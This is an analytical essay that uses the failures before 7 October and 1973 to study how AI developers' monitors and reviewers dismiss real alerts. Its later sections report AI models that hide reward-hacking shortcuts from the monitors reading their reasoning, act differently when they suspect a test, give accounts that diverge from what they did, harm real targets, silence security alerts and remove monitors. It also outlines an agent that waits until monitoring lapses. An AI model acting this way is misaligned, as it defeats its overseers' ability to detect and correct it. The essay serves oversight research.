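Much about that night is still disputed. The military and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, have published summaries of their own inquiries, but each has an interest in where the blame falls. Much of the other information comes from leaks. Helm (2026) reported in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that three years after the attack, Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry.

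### A plan that few officers took literally

According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, Israeli intelligence first uncovered Hamas's plan in 2018 and obtained a more detailed version, known as "Jericho Wall", in May 2022. Hamas intended to overrun the Gaza Division, which guards the border, and attack nearby towns and bases. Southern Command, the division's parent headquarters, had prepared for at most a few dozen attackers crossing at six to eight points, while Hamas's plan had 117 breach points.

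Most senior officers thought the document described forces Hamas hoped to build, not an attack it was about to launch. A Southern Command paper from November 2022 gave a large above-ground assault one of its roughly 60 pages and called it a "raid" instead of an "invasion".

Other officers never heard of the plan. Herzi Halevi, the military's chief of staff, has said he learned of it only in late October 2023. Some officers who studied it in the year before the attack did not know that Israel had found the core of the plan in 2018. This mattered because five years of work on a plan is better evidence of intent than a single document. People familiar with the testimony told Ynetnews that commanders who knew the plan's age might have asked for more troops.

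A noncommissioned officer in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, took the plan more seriously. Press reports call her "V." or "W.". She studied Hamas's training exercises and concluded that its forces were rehearsing Jericho Wall and could carry it out. Ilnai (2024) reports in *'The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7'* that the Gaza Division's intelligence officer called her scenario "imaginary" and the exercises "showmanship". She tried again in the last days before the attack. "It is no longer a plan only on paper," she wrote in an email reproduced in a study from IDA, an American defense research institute. According to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*, the division's intelligence officer told her that a raid was unlikely and put off discussing it until after the Sukkot holiday.

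According to Ilnai, V.'s warnings went no higher than the division, and neither did a Unit 8200 report from three weeks before the attack that described Hamas commandos practicing the capture of outposts, villages and hostages. The division had a smaller intelligence staff than Southern Command and little capacity for research, so the judgment rested largely with one officer. People at Southern Command have replied that V.'s warning was one report among many. Believing every alarmed sergeant would indeed produce many false alerts, but V. had compared the exercises with the plan, and calling her conclusion imaginary did not address that comparison.

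The soldiers who watched the border through cameras at Nahal Oz also reported what they saw. One of them, Amit Yerushalmi, later testified that about 30 pickup trucks of armed men drove along the fence three times a day and stopped at every position. The father of an observer who died in the attack says nobody analyzed the reports. Southern Command intelligence officials say they took the reports seriously but saw no change in Hamas's routine. Both accounts could be partly true, because the routine had grown over time. A person familiar with the command told Ilnai that Hamas had started with one truck, then sent ten, and eventually 30 every morning. Whether or not Hamas meant to accustom the Israelis to the convoys, anyone who compared each morning with the week before would have seen little change.

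The reluctance to speak up may have continued after the attack. In August 2026 the October Council, a campaign group of survivors and bereaved families, reported that soldiers and observers were still afraid to raise warnings (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026, *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns*).

### Five signs and their explanations

Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* summarizes the military's inquiry into that night. Officers explained the signs away mainly by pointing to similar events in the preceding weeks, months and years. Ynetnews' later article, *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals*, outlines four of the signs. The checks in the last column of this table are suggestions made with hindsight.

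| Sign | Explanation that night | A check that might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Dozens of SIM cards, some of them Israeli, came on in Gaza | This happens every few weeks | Find out what Hamas was doing on the earlier occasions |
| "Movements" within Hamas | Hamas feared an assassination after a leak from an Israeli cabinet meeting | See whether leaders were hiding or fighters were gathering |
| More unusual activity about an hour later | Routine checks | Compare the volume of messages with an ordinary night |
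| A local irregularity among Hamas's rocket units | None reported | Ask what could explain it together with the other signs |

The SIM cards caused the most concern, because fighters would need them to use their phones inside Israel. The Shin Bet counted 45, activated gradually between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack. Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025) reports that Shin Bet agents dismissed them because a similar number had been activated in the same period a year earlier. Ilnai, however, describes far more cards than on earlier occasions, across a wider area. Some early press reports put the number at a thousand, but the military and the Shin Bet called that figure false in a statement quoted by L'Orient Today. The public record therefore doesn't establish how closely the earlier activations resembled these.

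The precedent may not have been harmless either. The military later learned from captured documents and prisoners that Hamas had nearly launched a mass invasion in April 2022, October 2022 and April 2023, according to The Jerusalem Post. JNS cites a Channel 12 report that the emoji code telling fighters to switch to Israeli SIM cards for the attack had also preceded two failed attacks, in September 2022 and April 2023. The dates don't quite agree, and it is unclear from these accounts what the SIM cards of a year earlier were for. But if they were part of the near-invasion of autumn 2022, the Shin Bet was reassured by an earlier attempt at the same attack.

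Southern Command's intelligence officer did run a check that night. The command's indicator model for a raid was based on the expectation that Hamas's commandos, the Nukhba force, would enter tunnels near the border and their phones would drop off the network. Unit 8200 and the Shin Bet told him the phones were still in range. Hamas then attacked above ground, and the commandos took their phones with them. The check could detect only the kind of attack the command already expected. It is also unclear how good the data were, because the military's investigators said Unit 8200 had for years chosen not to track lower-ranking operatives.

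A less specific check, such as one on message volume, might have worked better. Military Intelligence later found that message traffic in Gaza had been unusually heavy that night, especially among the Nukhba. A source quoted in Israel Hayom's *The 'emoji code'* (2026) called this a basic indicator that anyone could have seen by comparing the traffic with an average night. But a former senior intelligence official said nobody could have spotted the emojis in time, because WhatsApp encrypts its messages.

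A lack of activity was also reassuring. Hamas had organized riots at the fence on Fridays that summer, but Friday 6 October was so quiet that a duty intelligence officer had "nothing to write" in the daily report.

### Partial pictures and protected sources

The military's investigators concluded that an alert would probably have gone out if one authority had seen all the information, but none did. Air Force officers got only part of it when Southern Command asked them for drones, and nobody briefed their commander. The head of Military Intelligence heard about the signs but took no part in the night's assessment. According to Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan*, the head of the operations division learned of the signs at 2:30 a.m., five hours after the first appeared, and nobody had ever briefed him on Jericho Wall. Halevi's aide woke him at about 3:30,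 and Halevi had to judge the SIM cards without knowing about the plan that would have suggested what they were for.

Some of Ilnai's sources disagree with the investigators. They say the night's intelligence didn't amount to a warning and no officer in any agency proposed an alert. A committee of experts under the retired general Sami Turgeman later sided with the investigators. According to its official summary, which JNS quotes, the intelligence "could and should have led to an alert". The signs seem to have justified some kind of alert, though probably not a forecast of anything as large as what followed.

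Knowing how a real warning could be explained away did not stop commanders from doing it. Ynetnews reports that in July 2022 Yaron Finkelman, then a senior operations officer, concluded that Hamas could surprise Israel only if it disguised an attack as a drill or if Israel mistook its raised readiness for a reaction to an Israeli threat. Fifteen months later, Finkelman was in charge of Southern Command, and his officers were explaining the signs in much the same two ways.

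Officers also worried that a visible response would show Hamas what Israel could monitor. To protect their sources, they decided not to tell the soldiers on the border about the signs. Israel National News, citing Channel 12, reports that they also wanted to avoid provoking Hamas. The main instruction was to raise readiness without moving tanks or scrambling aircraft. Commanders asked for two drones, brought an attack helicopter closer and recalled some officers from home, but left battalion commanders on leave. The division's 671 soldiers got no alert, and 157 of them died that day.

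The investigators thought the military could have improved its readiness without exposing its sources. An AI developer faces a similar choice when an alert comes from a confidential detection method. A reviewer can often pass on an instruction, such as "pause this agent", without explaining what triggered the alert.

Some of the missing context may have been lost before any officer read a report. Roni Numa, the retired general who heads the military's inquiry into Jericho Wall, said he was shocked that some people in the units had thought speech-to-text software could replace Arabic specialists (Israel National News, *This is how the intelligence failure happened*, 2026). In the reported remarks, he doesn't identify any message that the software got wrong, but they are still a useful caution for reviewers who read a model's summary of a transcript instead of the transcript.

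### What an innocent explanation is worth

An innocent explanation can make a sign uninformative, but it shouldn't make it reassuring. The cabinet leak was real, and it gave Hamas a reason to be nervous. If Hamas would have raised its alertness after the leak whether or not it was planning an attack, the raised alertness had a likelihood ratio of one and should have left the odds of an attack unchanged. The officers believed that Hamas was deterred, so they started from very low odds, and such a sign would have left those odds low. People can fit each new piece of evidence to what they already expect in this way without making any obvious mistake.

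The more signs are explained separately, the less likely it is that all the explanations are right. If five independent explanations each have an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 33 percent. A wrong explanation leaves a sign with no known cause, though that doesn't mean an attack is coming. A single explanation for all the signs avoids this problem, which may be why fear of assassination was so attractive.

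Precedents are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose Hamas had activated SIM cards on twenty earlier nights and no attack had followed. The true share of such nights that lead to an attack could still be as high as 14 percent, and even a one percent chance would have justified keeping some people up that night. The duty officer at the Pearl Harbor radar center had less evidence than that when he assumed the approaching aircraft were American bombers.

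An alert can point to a real problem even when no visible harm follows. A developer's archive of dismissed alerts includes some that someone investigated and others that someone closed without checking. If a triage model learns from both, or searches both for similar cases, it can wrongly dismiss a new alert because a similar one was wrongly dismissed before. The archive should record which dismissals someone verified.

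### Rare targets and tired reviewers

Reviewers might miss more real cases simply because real cases are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rayed luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

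Wolfe and colleagues replicated the effect in 2007, in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*. They concluded that when targets were rare, observers could still tell them from other objects about as well, but were less willing to report one. The effect also appears among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If you don't find it often, you often don't find it*, added mammograms with known answers to the routine work of a breast screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers there, compared with 12 percent when they read the same images in a set that was half cancers.

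In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, however, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let observers take back their last answer, and most of the extra misses of rare targets disappeared. This suggests that some observers noticed the target just after pressing the wrong key. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) gave observers the same option with more realistic luggage images, but the observers still often missed rare targets.

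Reading a transcript is slower and more deliberate than searching an image, so these rates are only a rough guide. But at rates like these, a pipeline whose monitors have lower recall could catch more harmful runs. In the earlier example of ten million runs, the first monitor had 90 percent recall and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of harmless runs, so fewer than one alert in a thousand was real. If reviewers missed 30 percent of the real alerts, the pipeline would catch 63 percent of harmful runs. Having an independent second monitor recheck only the flagged runs lowered recall to 81 percent but made about one alert in thirteen real. If reviewers then missed 16 percent of the real alerts, the pipeline would catch 68 percent of harmful runs.

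Fatigue from false alerts is harder to measure than rarity, and the two are easily confused. The best-known setting is the security operations center, the team that watches an organization's computers for intrusions. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed and interviewed staff at these centers. The staff confirmed that false alarms were very common and attributed most of them to "benign triggers", where a rule correctly detects a suspicious pattern that has a legitimate cause in that organization. Reviewers can't dismiss these at a glance because they have to know the local context. The study describes what practitioners think and doesn't measure how many attacks tired analysts miss.

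Medicine has better data on how people respond to alerts. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied primary care clinicians' responses to automated reminders and alerts. Each additional reminder in a visit made clinicians 30 percent less likely to accept a given one, and they also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. But the researchers found no effect of workload itself, and no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a newly introduced alert. Many reminders deserve to be ignored, so acceptance rates don't show how well clinicians recognize danger. Still, the results suggest that a developer should remove duplicate alerts before worrying about the total number.

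### Language models that closed alerts too soon

A language model can dismiss real attacks for bad reasons, even though it reads each alert afresh and doesn't get tired. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded activity on a company's network and gave agents 1,247 security alerts to sort, 225 of them caused by attacks. The agents could search the surrounding logs before dismissing or escalating each alert.

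The researchers compared five common ways of organizing the agent's reasoning, all with GPT-4.1, now an old model. The best missed 40 percent of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70 percent. More computation didn't help. The best method used the fewest tokens, making a few searches and then answering in one pass.

Many of the mistakes followed searches that returned nothing. Agents using one method, in which each result guided the next search, dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when none of their searches found any records, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one did. An empty result shows only that one search found nothing, perhaps because the agent searched the wrong machine or hour. Southern Command's check of the commandos' phones had the same weakness. Across the five methods, agents dismissed 937 harmless alerts and 211 attack alerts without finding any records. Treating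 an empty search as an all-clear was therefore right 82 percent of the time, and it would seem even more reliable where attacks are rarer.

Asking an agent to review its own work made its decisions less accurate. With one self-review method, the agent changed 95 decisions, of which 16 were corrections and 79 were new mistakes. With another, it made 25 corrections and 132 new mistakes. In the first method, the agent made most of its changes after only rereading the evidence it already had.

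The agents also put no more work into dismissals than into escalations. Four of the five methods found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though an analyst checks escalated alerts and dismissed ones may never be looked at again.

Tsegai and colleagues then redesigned the process. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and a third makes the decision or asks for more evidence. Escalating an alert requires concrete evidence of malicious activity, while dismissing one requires either positive evidence that the activity was benign or a search thorough enough to justify closing the alert. The system made an average of 4.79 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one, or 2.78 and 1.93 counting only the searches that found something. It missed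 3.1 percent of attack alerts and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts, hardly more than the 18 percent that were real attacks. It cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with 2 to 11 cents for the original methods.

The improvement in recall seems to come mainly from better investigation, including the instruction to record an empty search as a gap, and probably not from the challenge. The final decision differed from the investigator's verdict 31 times, each time correctly clearing a harmless alert that the investigator had wanted to escalate, so it never caught an attack that the investigator had wanted to dismiss. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, the investigator alone caught the same 93 percent of attacks as the full system, using less than a fifth of the tokens but raising more false alarms.

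The benchmark is also easier than it looks. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught 98 percent of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than the redesigned system. The agents had no access to this information, so the comparison between methods is still informative. But the 3.1 percent miss rate may not carry over to harder alerts. The redesigned system missed four of the five alerts from the rarer stages of the attack.

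It did better on a second recording with more varied attacks, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. It missed the other because the investigator searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs, so the search returned only the original alert. All three agents accepted that as enough to dismiss the alert.

### Making a dismissal harder to get wrong

The simplest safeguard is to require a reason and a check for every dismissal. If a reviewer thinks an agent kept retrying a login because the server was down, the reviewer writes that down, looks at the server's log, and records what it showed. "No fault found" and "the log was unavailable" are different results, and neither supports the explanation. If the reason is that a similar earlier case was harmless, the reviewer checks whether anyone verified that it was.

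The triage study is the best support for this rule, although it changed several things at once. The rule is practical only after good filtering. If each check took as long as reading the alert, checking would double the review time in the same example. That is manageable after the second monitor's recheck, but without the recheck a model would have to do most of the checking.

For a difficult alert, a reviewer can also compare rival explanations. Intelligence services have a formal method for this called analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, marks how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it. Here is an example for an agent that used another team's password.

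| Evidence | Fixing a broken login | Getting around a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| The server refused the agent's own password | Fits | Fits |
| The agent tried several other routes | Fits | Fits |
| The server's log shows no fault | Fits poorly | Fits |
| The agent's summary leaves out the borrowed password | Fits poorly | Fits |

The top two rows fit both explanations, so they don't help to choose between them, even though a reviewer probably notices them first. The table also shows which missing fact would be most useful, such as whether the other team had given permission.

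Experiments give the analysis of competing hypotheses less support than its popularity suggests. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner et al., 2008) found that it reduced bias only among people with no experience of intelligence analysis. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not. Those who used it skipped some of the steps, the evidence that it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that analysts who used the method were better at judging which information was useful, but slightly worse at estimating probabilities. Adjusting the analysts' estimates to add up to 100 percent, then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61 percent.

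A developer could reasonably keep the table for choosing the next check, without counting the marks to reach a verdict. To reach the verdict, two or three reviewers could separately estimate the probability of misbehavior and average their estimates.

Reviewers should sometimes reopen old dismissals when a new alert arrives. Linking alerts by agent, resource and time finds some of the relevant dismissals, and indexing them by the reason given also helps. If reviewers attributed 40 alerts to a server fault and the server team then reports that there was none, all 40 are unexplained again, and rereading them would take a little over three hours. On 7 October, one person with a list of the night's explanations would have seen how often "this has happened before" appeared.

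The evidence for reopening alerts is mostly historical. The investigators thought a full picture would have produced an alert, which supports reopening, but they already knew what had happened that night. The redesigned triage system could return to an investigation for another round, but with GPT-4.1 it never did. Extra rounds helped one of the other models that Tsegai and colleagues tried, correcting seven mistakes and adding none. They hurt a much weaker model, correcting 18 mistakes but adding 33. Reopening an alert is probably worth the time only with new evidence or a different reviewer.

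Limiting each reviewer's load is sensible, but none of these studies establishes what the limit should be. Ancker and colleagues' results support grouping repeated alerts into one case before cutting reviewers' hours. Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and immediate feedback kept observers alert when targets became rare again. Shorter hours alone might not do this. To look for its own limit, a developer can have a second reviewer recheck 200 dismissals, half from the first hour of a shift and half from the last. If the later dismissals contain clearly more mistakes, the shifts are too long.

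Any limit also leaves some alerts unread. The system should list these as unexamined, because if it marks them "dismissed" when they expire, they will look like harmless precedents to the next reviewer who searches for one.

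## Allowing for deception and deliberate noise

An innocent explanation is most persuasive when the same thing has happened many times before, and an opponent who knows this can arrange the repetitions. Egypt did this before it attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. It is less clear how much the repetitions mattered, because Israeli intelligence had also done much to mislead itself.

### A small war that nobody expected

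Israel had held Egypt's Sinai Peninsula since 1967. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, could neither reconquer it nor get Israel to negotiate over it. Bar-Joseph (2009), in *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*, describes the plan Sadat gave the army in October 1972. Egyptian troops would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip up to about 10 kilometers wide, where anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian side could still protect them. The fighting would push the superpowers to get Israel to negotiate.

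Israel's military intelligence service, AMAN, believed that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft that could attack Israeli air bases and missiles that could deter Israeli raids deep into Egypt. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, instead identifies the missing weapon as mobile air defenses, which Egypt would have needed to occupy most of Sinai. In both versions, AMAN reasoned soundly about a war to recover the peninsula, but its reasoning did not apply to a war for 10 kilometers, which was all Sadat planned. He hid this limited aim even from Syria, his ally.

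AMAN also assumed that Syria would not fight without Egypt, so its forecast for both fronts depended on whether Egypt had acquired certain weapons. Until it had, extra tanks on the canal could not change the estimate. Contrary reports may never have accumulated. Bar, a former Israeli intelligence officer, recounts that a former head of Unit 8200 looked for them after the war and found that analysts had judged most of them unreliable and never filed them. This is one man's recollection of a conversation in 1980, but an AI developer that deletes the transcripts behind dismissed alerts would have a similar gap in its records.

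### Twenty mobilizations and one expensive alert

Egypt's army began practicing for the crossing in late 1972. By common accounts, it called up reservists and sent them home about twenty times in 1973.

Israel did respond once, in the spring. AMAN's director, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely, but the chief of staff, David Elazar, had the army prepare for it anyway. The alert, known as Blue-White, ran into August, and no war came. Sadat later called the scare a deliberate deception and said it cost Israel about $10 million. Historians still disagree about whether he was bluffing or had meant to attack and postponed it. If he postponed it, the alert was justified, but either way people remembered it as a false alarm and Zeira looked like the better judge.

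Repetition lowers a warning sign's likelihood ratio. Suppose Egypt would certainly mobilize in the week before an attack, and otherwise mobilized in about one week a year. A mobilization would then have a likelihood ratio of 50, and would raise a 1 in 500 chance of an attack that week to about 9 percent. But Egypt mobilized twenty times in the forty weeks before the war, or every other week. That lowers the ratio to two, so the same mobilization raises the chance to only 0.4 percent.

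This can happen even when no one is tired or careless. An analyst who updated perfectly would have learned to discount Egyptian mobilizations, because Egypt had made them uninformative. Israel could hardly have responded to all of them either. At $10 million each, twenty alerts would have cost $200 million, and the US Department of Defense's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* notes that Israel could not keep its reservists in the field for long without wrecking its economy.

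### What Egypt could not rehearse

In the first days of October, Israeli intelligence attributed the build-up on the canal to annual exercises, according to The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming*. On 3 October the Pentagon's intelligence agency judged that the Syrian movements and the Egyptian readiness were "coincidental". American agreement added little, because the CIA, at least, relied mostly on Israeli estimates of the likelihood of war, as Bar-Joseph points out.

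Other signs came from outside the Egyptian army's routine. King Hussein of Jordan warned Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, ten days before the attack. The Soviet Union, which had learned of the plan, evacuated its personnel's families from Egypt, and American and Israeli intelligence noticed immediately. Sadat was furious because the evacuation threatened to reveal what he had spent months disguising. Egypt's exercises had not made this sign any less informative. If such an evacuation were fifty times as likely before a war as at other times, it would have raised the 0.4 percent to about 17 percent.

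The day before the attack, AMAN still rated the likelihood of war as "low". That night Ashraf Marwan, an adviser to Sadat and Israel's best source in Egypt, told the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that the attack would come the next day. (Some accounts say he was a double agent.) The warning reached Israel at 4 a.m., ten hours before the first shells. Israeli doctrine called for at least 48 hours' warning, because reservists made up about 80 percent of the ground forces. Elazar asked for immediate general mobilization, but according to Ahram Online's *Fifty years on*, Meir and her defense minister, Moshe Dayan, preferred a "quiet mobilisation". The first reservists were just reaching their bases when the war began, and only three of the 300 tanks on the canal front were in position.

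Egyptian writers credit the surprise to their side's planning. Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War*, for example, calls it "masterfully realised". The Department of Defense history puts more weight on American and Israeli contempt for Sadat. Contempt seems the stronger explanation for the last week, when the best evidence was outside Egypt's control and AMAN still explained it away. The exercises probably mattered more before then, by making the troop movements look ordinary. AMAN's assumption was already so strong that it needed only modest help from deception.

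### Does crying wolf wear out a warning?

Popular accounts such as The Week's *Sadat cried wolf-wolf; Israel turned a deaf ear* (2026) present 1973 as a case of crying wolf. The cry-wolf effect is a loss of trust in warnings after earlier ones have proved false. It differs from the discounting in the calculation above, which concerned the enemy's movements and was mathematically correct. People show the cry-wolf effect when they trust a warning less than its record justifies, or stop responding when responding would still be worthwhile.

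Laboratory experiments find the cry-wolf effect fairly easily. The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, in *Cry Wolf* (1984), threatened volunteers with electric shocks, canceled the threat and then repeated it, and found weaker physical signs of fear the second time. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave 138 students a tracking task that alarms interrupted. Depending on the group, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be true. This is a poor strategy, because someone who answers a quarter of the alarms, and can't tell which are true, will miss three quarters of the real ones. If one in thirteen alerts were real, a reviewer who did the same would miss about 92 percent of the real ones.

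Field results are more mixed. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm records and found that expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher. The areas may differ in other ways that the analysis didn't capture, but the result is hard to dismiss. By contrast, in *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) asked coastal residents of the Carolinas about two hurricane evacuations in the same season and found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on their later decision about whether to evacuate.

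The most relevant study for monitoring may be *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), which analyzed 495 automated warnings that two aircraft were getting too close. Forty-five percent were false. Centers with more false alerts had more alerts that nobody responded to, but there was no evidence that controllers ignored the true ones or reacted to them more slowly. Controllers had often moved the aircraft before the warning. They could see the traffic themselves, so they didn't have to decide whether to trust the alarm.

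That suggests giving reviewers quick access to the underlying evidence before putting a lot of effort into reducing false alarms. Telling them how likely an alert is to be right may help too. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide whether to salt a town's roads on the advice of a program that was sometimes wrong. Slightly fewer false alarms made no significant difference, but adding a probability to the forecast improved both compliance and decisions. The cry wolf effect exists but is weaker and easier to avoid than the fable suggests, which fits the clinicians in the previous section, who showed no sign of gradually tuning out a new alert.

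### Misleading evidence with nobody behind it

The records that AI monitors read can be misleading for three different reasons, and Egypt's example fits only one. The most common reason is the volume of routine activity. Agents retry refused logins, hit broken servers and leave untidy notes, and none of it is meant to hide anything.

The arithmetic is the same as for Egypt's mobilizations. Suppose half of all seriously misbehaving runs include repeated attempts to get past a refusal, and 1 percent of harmless runs do. The likelihood ratio is 50. If a new model is more persistent, and 10 percent of its harmless runs include such attempts, the ratio falls to five. A developer would then need to recheck its thresholds after every model release, because a sign that was informative for one model may be of little use for the next.

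Ordinary volume doesn't react to the monitor, so a developer can measure it and subtract it. The measurement stays valid until the agents or their work change.

### Training that changes the words and not the conduct

A second kind of misleading evidence comes from the developer's own training. AI models learn partly by trial and error, with a reward for good results, and sometimes find a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task properly. Many models mention the shortcut in their written reasoning, where a monitor can read it. If the developer penalizes the model for mentioning the shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by using it without mentioning it.

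Google described a small case of this in its October 2026 reporting on Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures do not describe Argon.

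| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Openly discussed shortcuts thus fell by 61 percent, at least as measured by vocabulary, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone watching only that number. But the solutions themselves looked slightly worse. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 percent as their typical features, 1,000 shortcuts became 1,260, and the unmentioned ones rose from 112 to about 459, roughly a fourfold increase in the cases that are hardest to catch by monitoring the reasoning.

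The same figures are also somewhat reassuring, since the model still mentioned 61 percent of its shortcuts at the end. A monitor that read for meaning instead of counting words would presumably have caught more. In a similar Google run, where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model.

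None of this requires an intention to deceive. The closest match in the intelligence cases comes from Israel's own services before 2023. Bar argues that analysts unconsciously censored themselves to stay relevant and avoid annoying politicians, and that they worded their warnings ambiguously. They had learned which words brought trouble and left them out, but this did not reduce the danger to Israel.

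Reasoning may become less informative even without a penalty. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the full version of AISI's December findings, reports that monitorability is in some respects weakening faster than expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on those findings, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. When a model needs to write less in order to think, its monitor has less to read, whatever the model's motives.

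### Agents that suspect a test

The remaining possibility is an agent that acts to mislead its monitors. To do that well, it would have to know when they are watching, so researchers have started to measure how often models suspect they are being tested.

In one of AISI's pre-deployment tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor. The first two results show models thinking about being observed, but the third is the most troubling because it shows a change in the reasoning that monitors use as evidence.

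The models were being tested, so suspecting a test was a sign of competence, not deception. The suspicion matters if it changes their behavior, and cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic has hardly estimated this effect. In Anthropic's automated audits, investigators used tools that read a model's internal states. They linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. These percentages don't show how much the behavior changed or whether the choices got better or worse.

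Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the runs it thinks are real and 0.1 percent of those it suspects are tests. If it suspects 96 percent of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of about 0.14 percent. If it rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, the rate there will be about seven times higher. Apollo Research (2026) warns of a more extreme case, in which a model capable of deception looks harmless throughout testing and then behaves differently in use.

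A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also make its behavior worse. During AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real people and organizations outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A reviewer who reads "this is only a simulation" in a transcript therefore can't tell whether the model was mistaken or making an excuse. The researchers recommend counting the bad behavior as important evidence either way.

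Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The models may have been better trained or may have detected that they were being tested. Israel had much the same problem interpreting quiet on the canal, which could mean that Egypt was deterred or being careful.

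Some evidence suggests that a model's account of its own actions may be unreliable. AISI gave models a history that included reasoning about sabotage, then examined the cases in which they actively continued the sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning and its outward account diverged in 65 percent of those cases, compared with 5 to 8 percent for two earlier models. AISI doesn't know why. The percentages cover only runs in which the model continued the sabotage, so they don't measure how often models commit sabotage in ordinary use. Outside constructed tests, agents at OpenAI have weakened monitoring, tried to alter their own records or given false accounts of what they did in internal incidents, according to 凤凰网 and Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor*.

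### How far agents resemble Egypt

Sadat had a goal that Israel opposed, kept it secret for a year, and chose the day of the attack. Most agent misbehavior found so far looks different, because it serves the assigned task. Mythos 5 had been told to retrieve a protected piece of data, and it went beyond the intended scope while trying to do so in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A configuration error had made another evaluation impossible to solve, and a model tried so persistently to cheat on it that it set off a security alert at AISI. Even in the incidents Kovacs describes, the agents had read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring.

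An agent that cuts corners to finish a task will tend to do so whenever it meets the same obstacle, so a developer can find the behavior and estimate how common it is by sampling runs at random. An agent with a hidden aim could behave perfectly in nearly every run and wait for a good moment. The developer would learn very little about that agent from random samples, just as a random sample of days in 1973 could easily have missed the Yom Kippur War. Egypt attacked on the holiest day of the Jewish calendar, and an agent might similarly act on a weekend when the monitor is down for maintenance.

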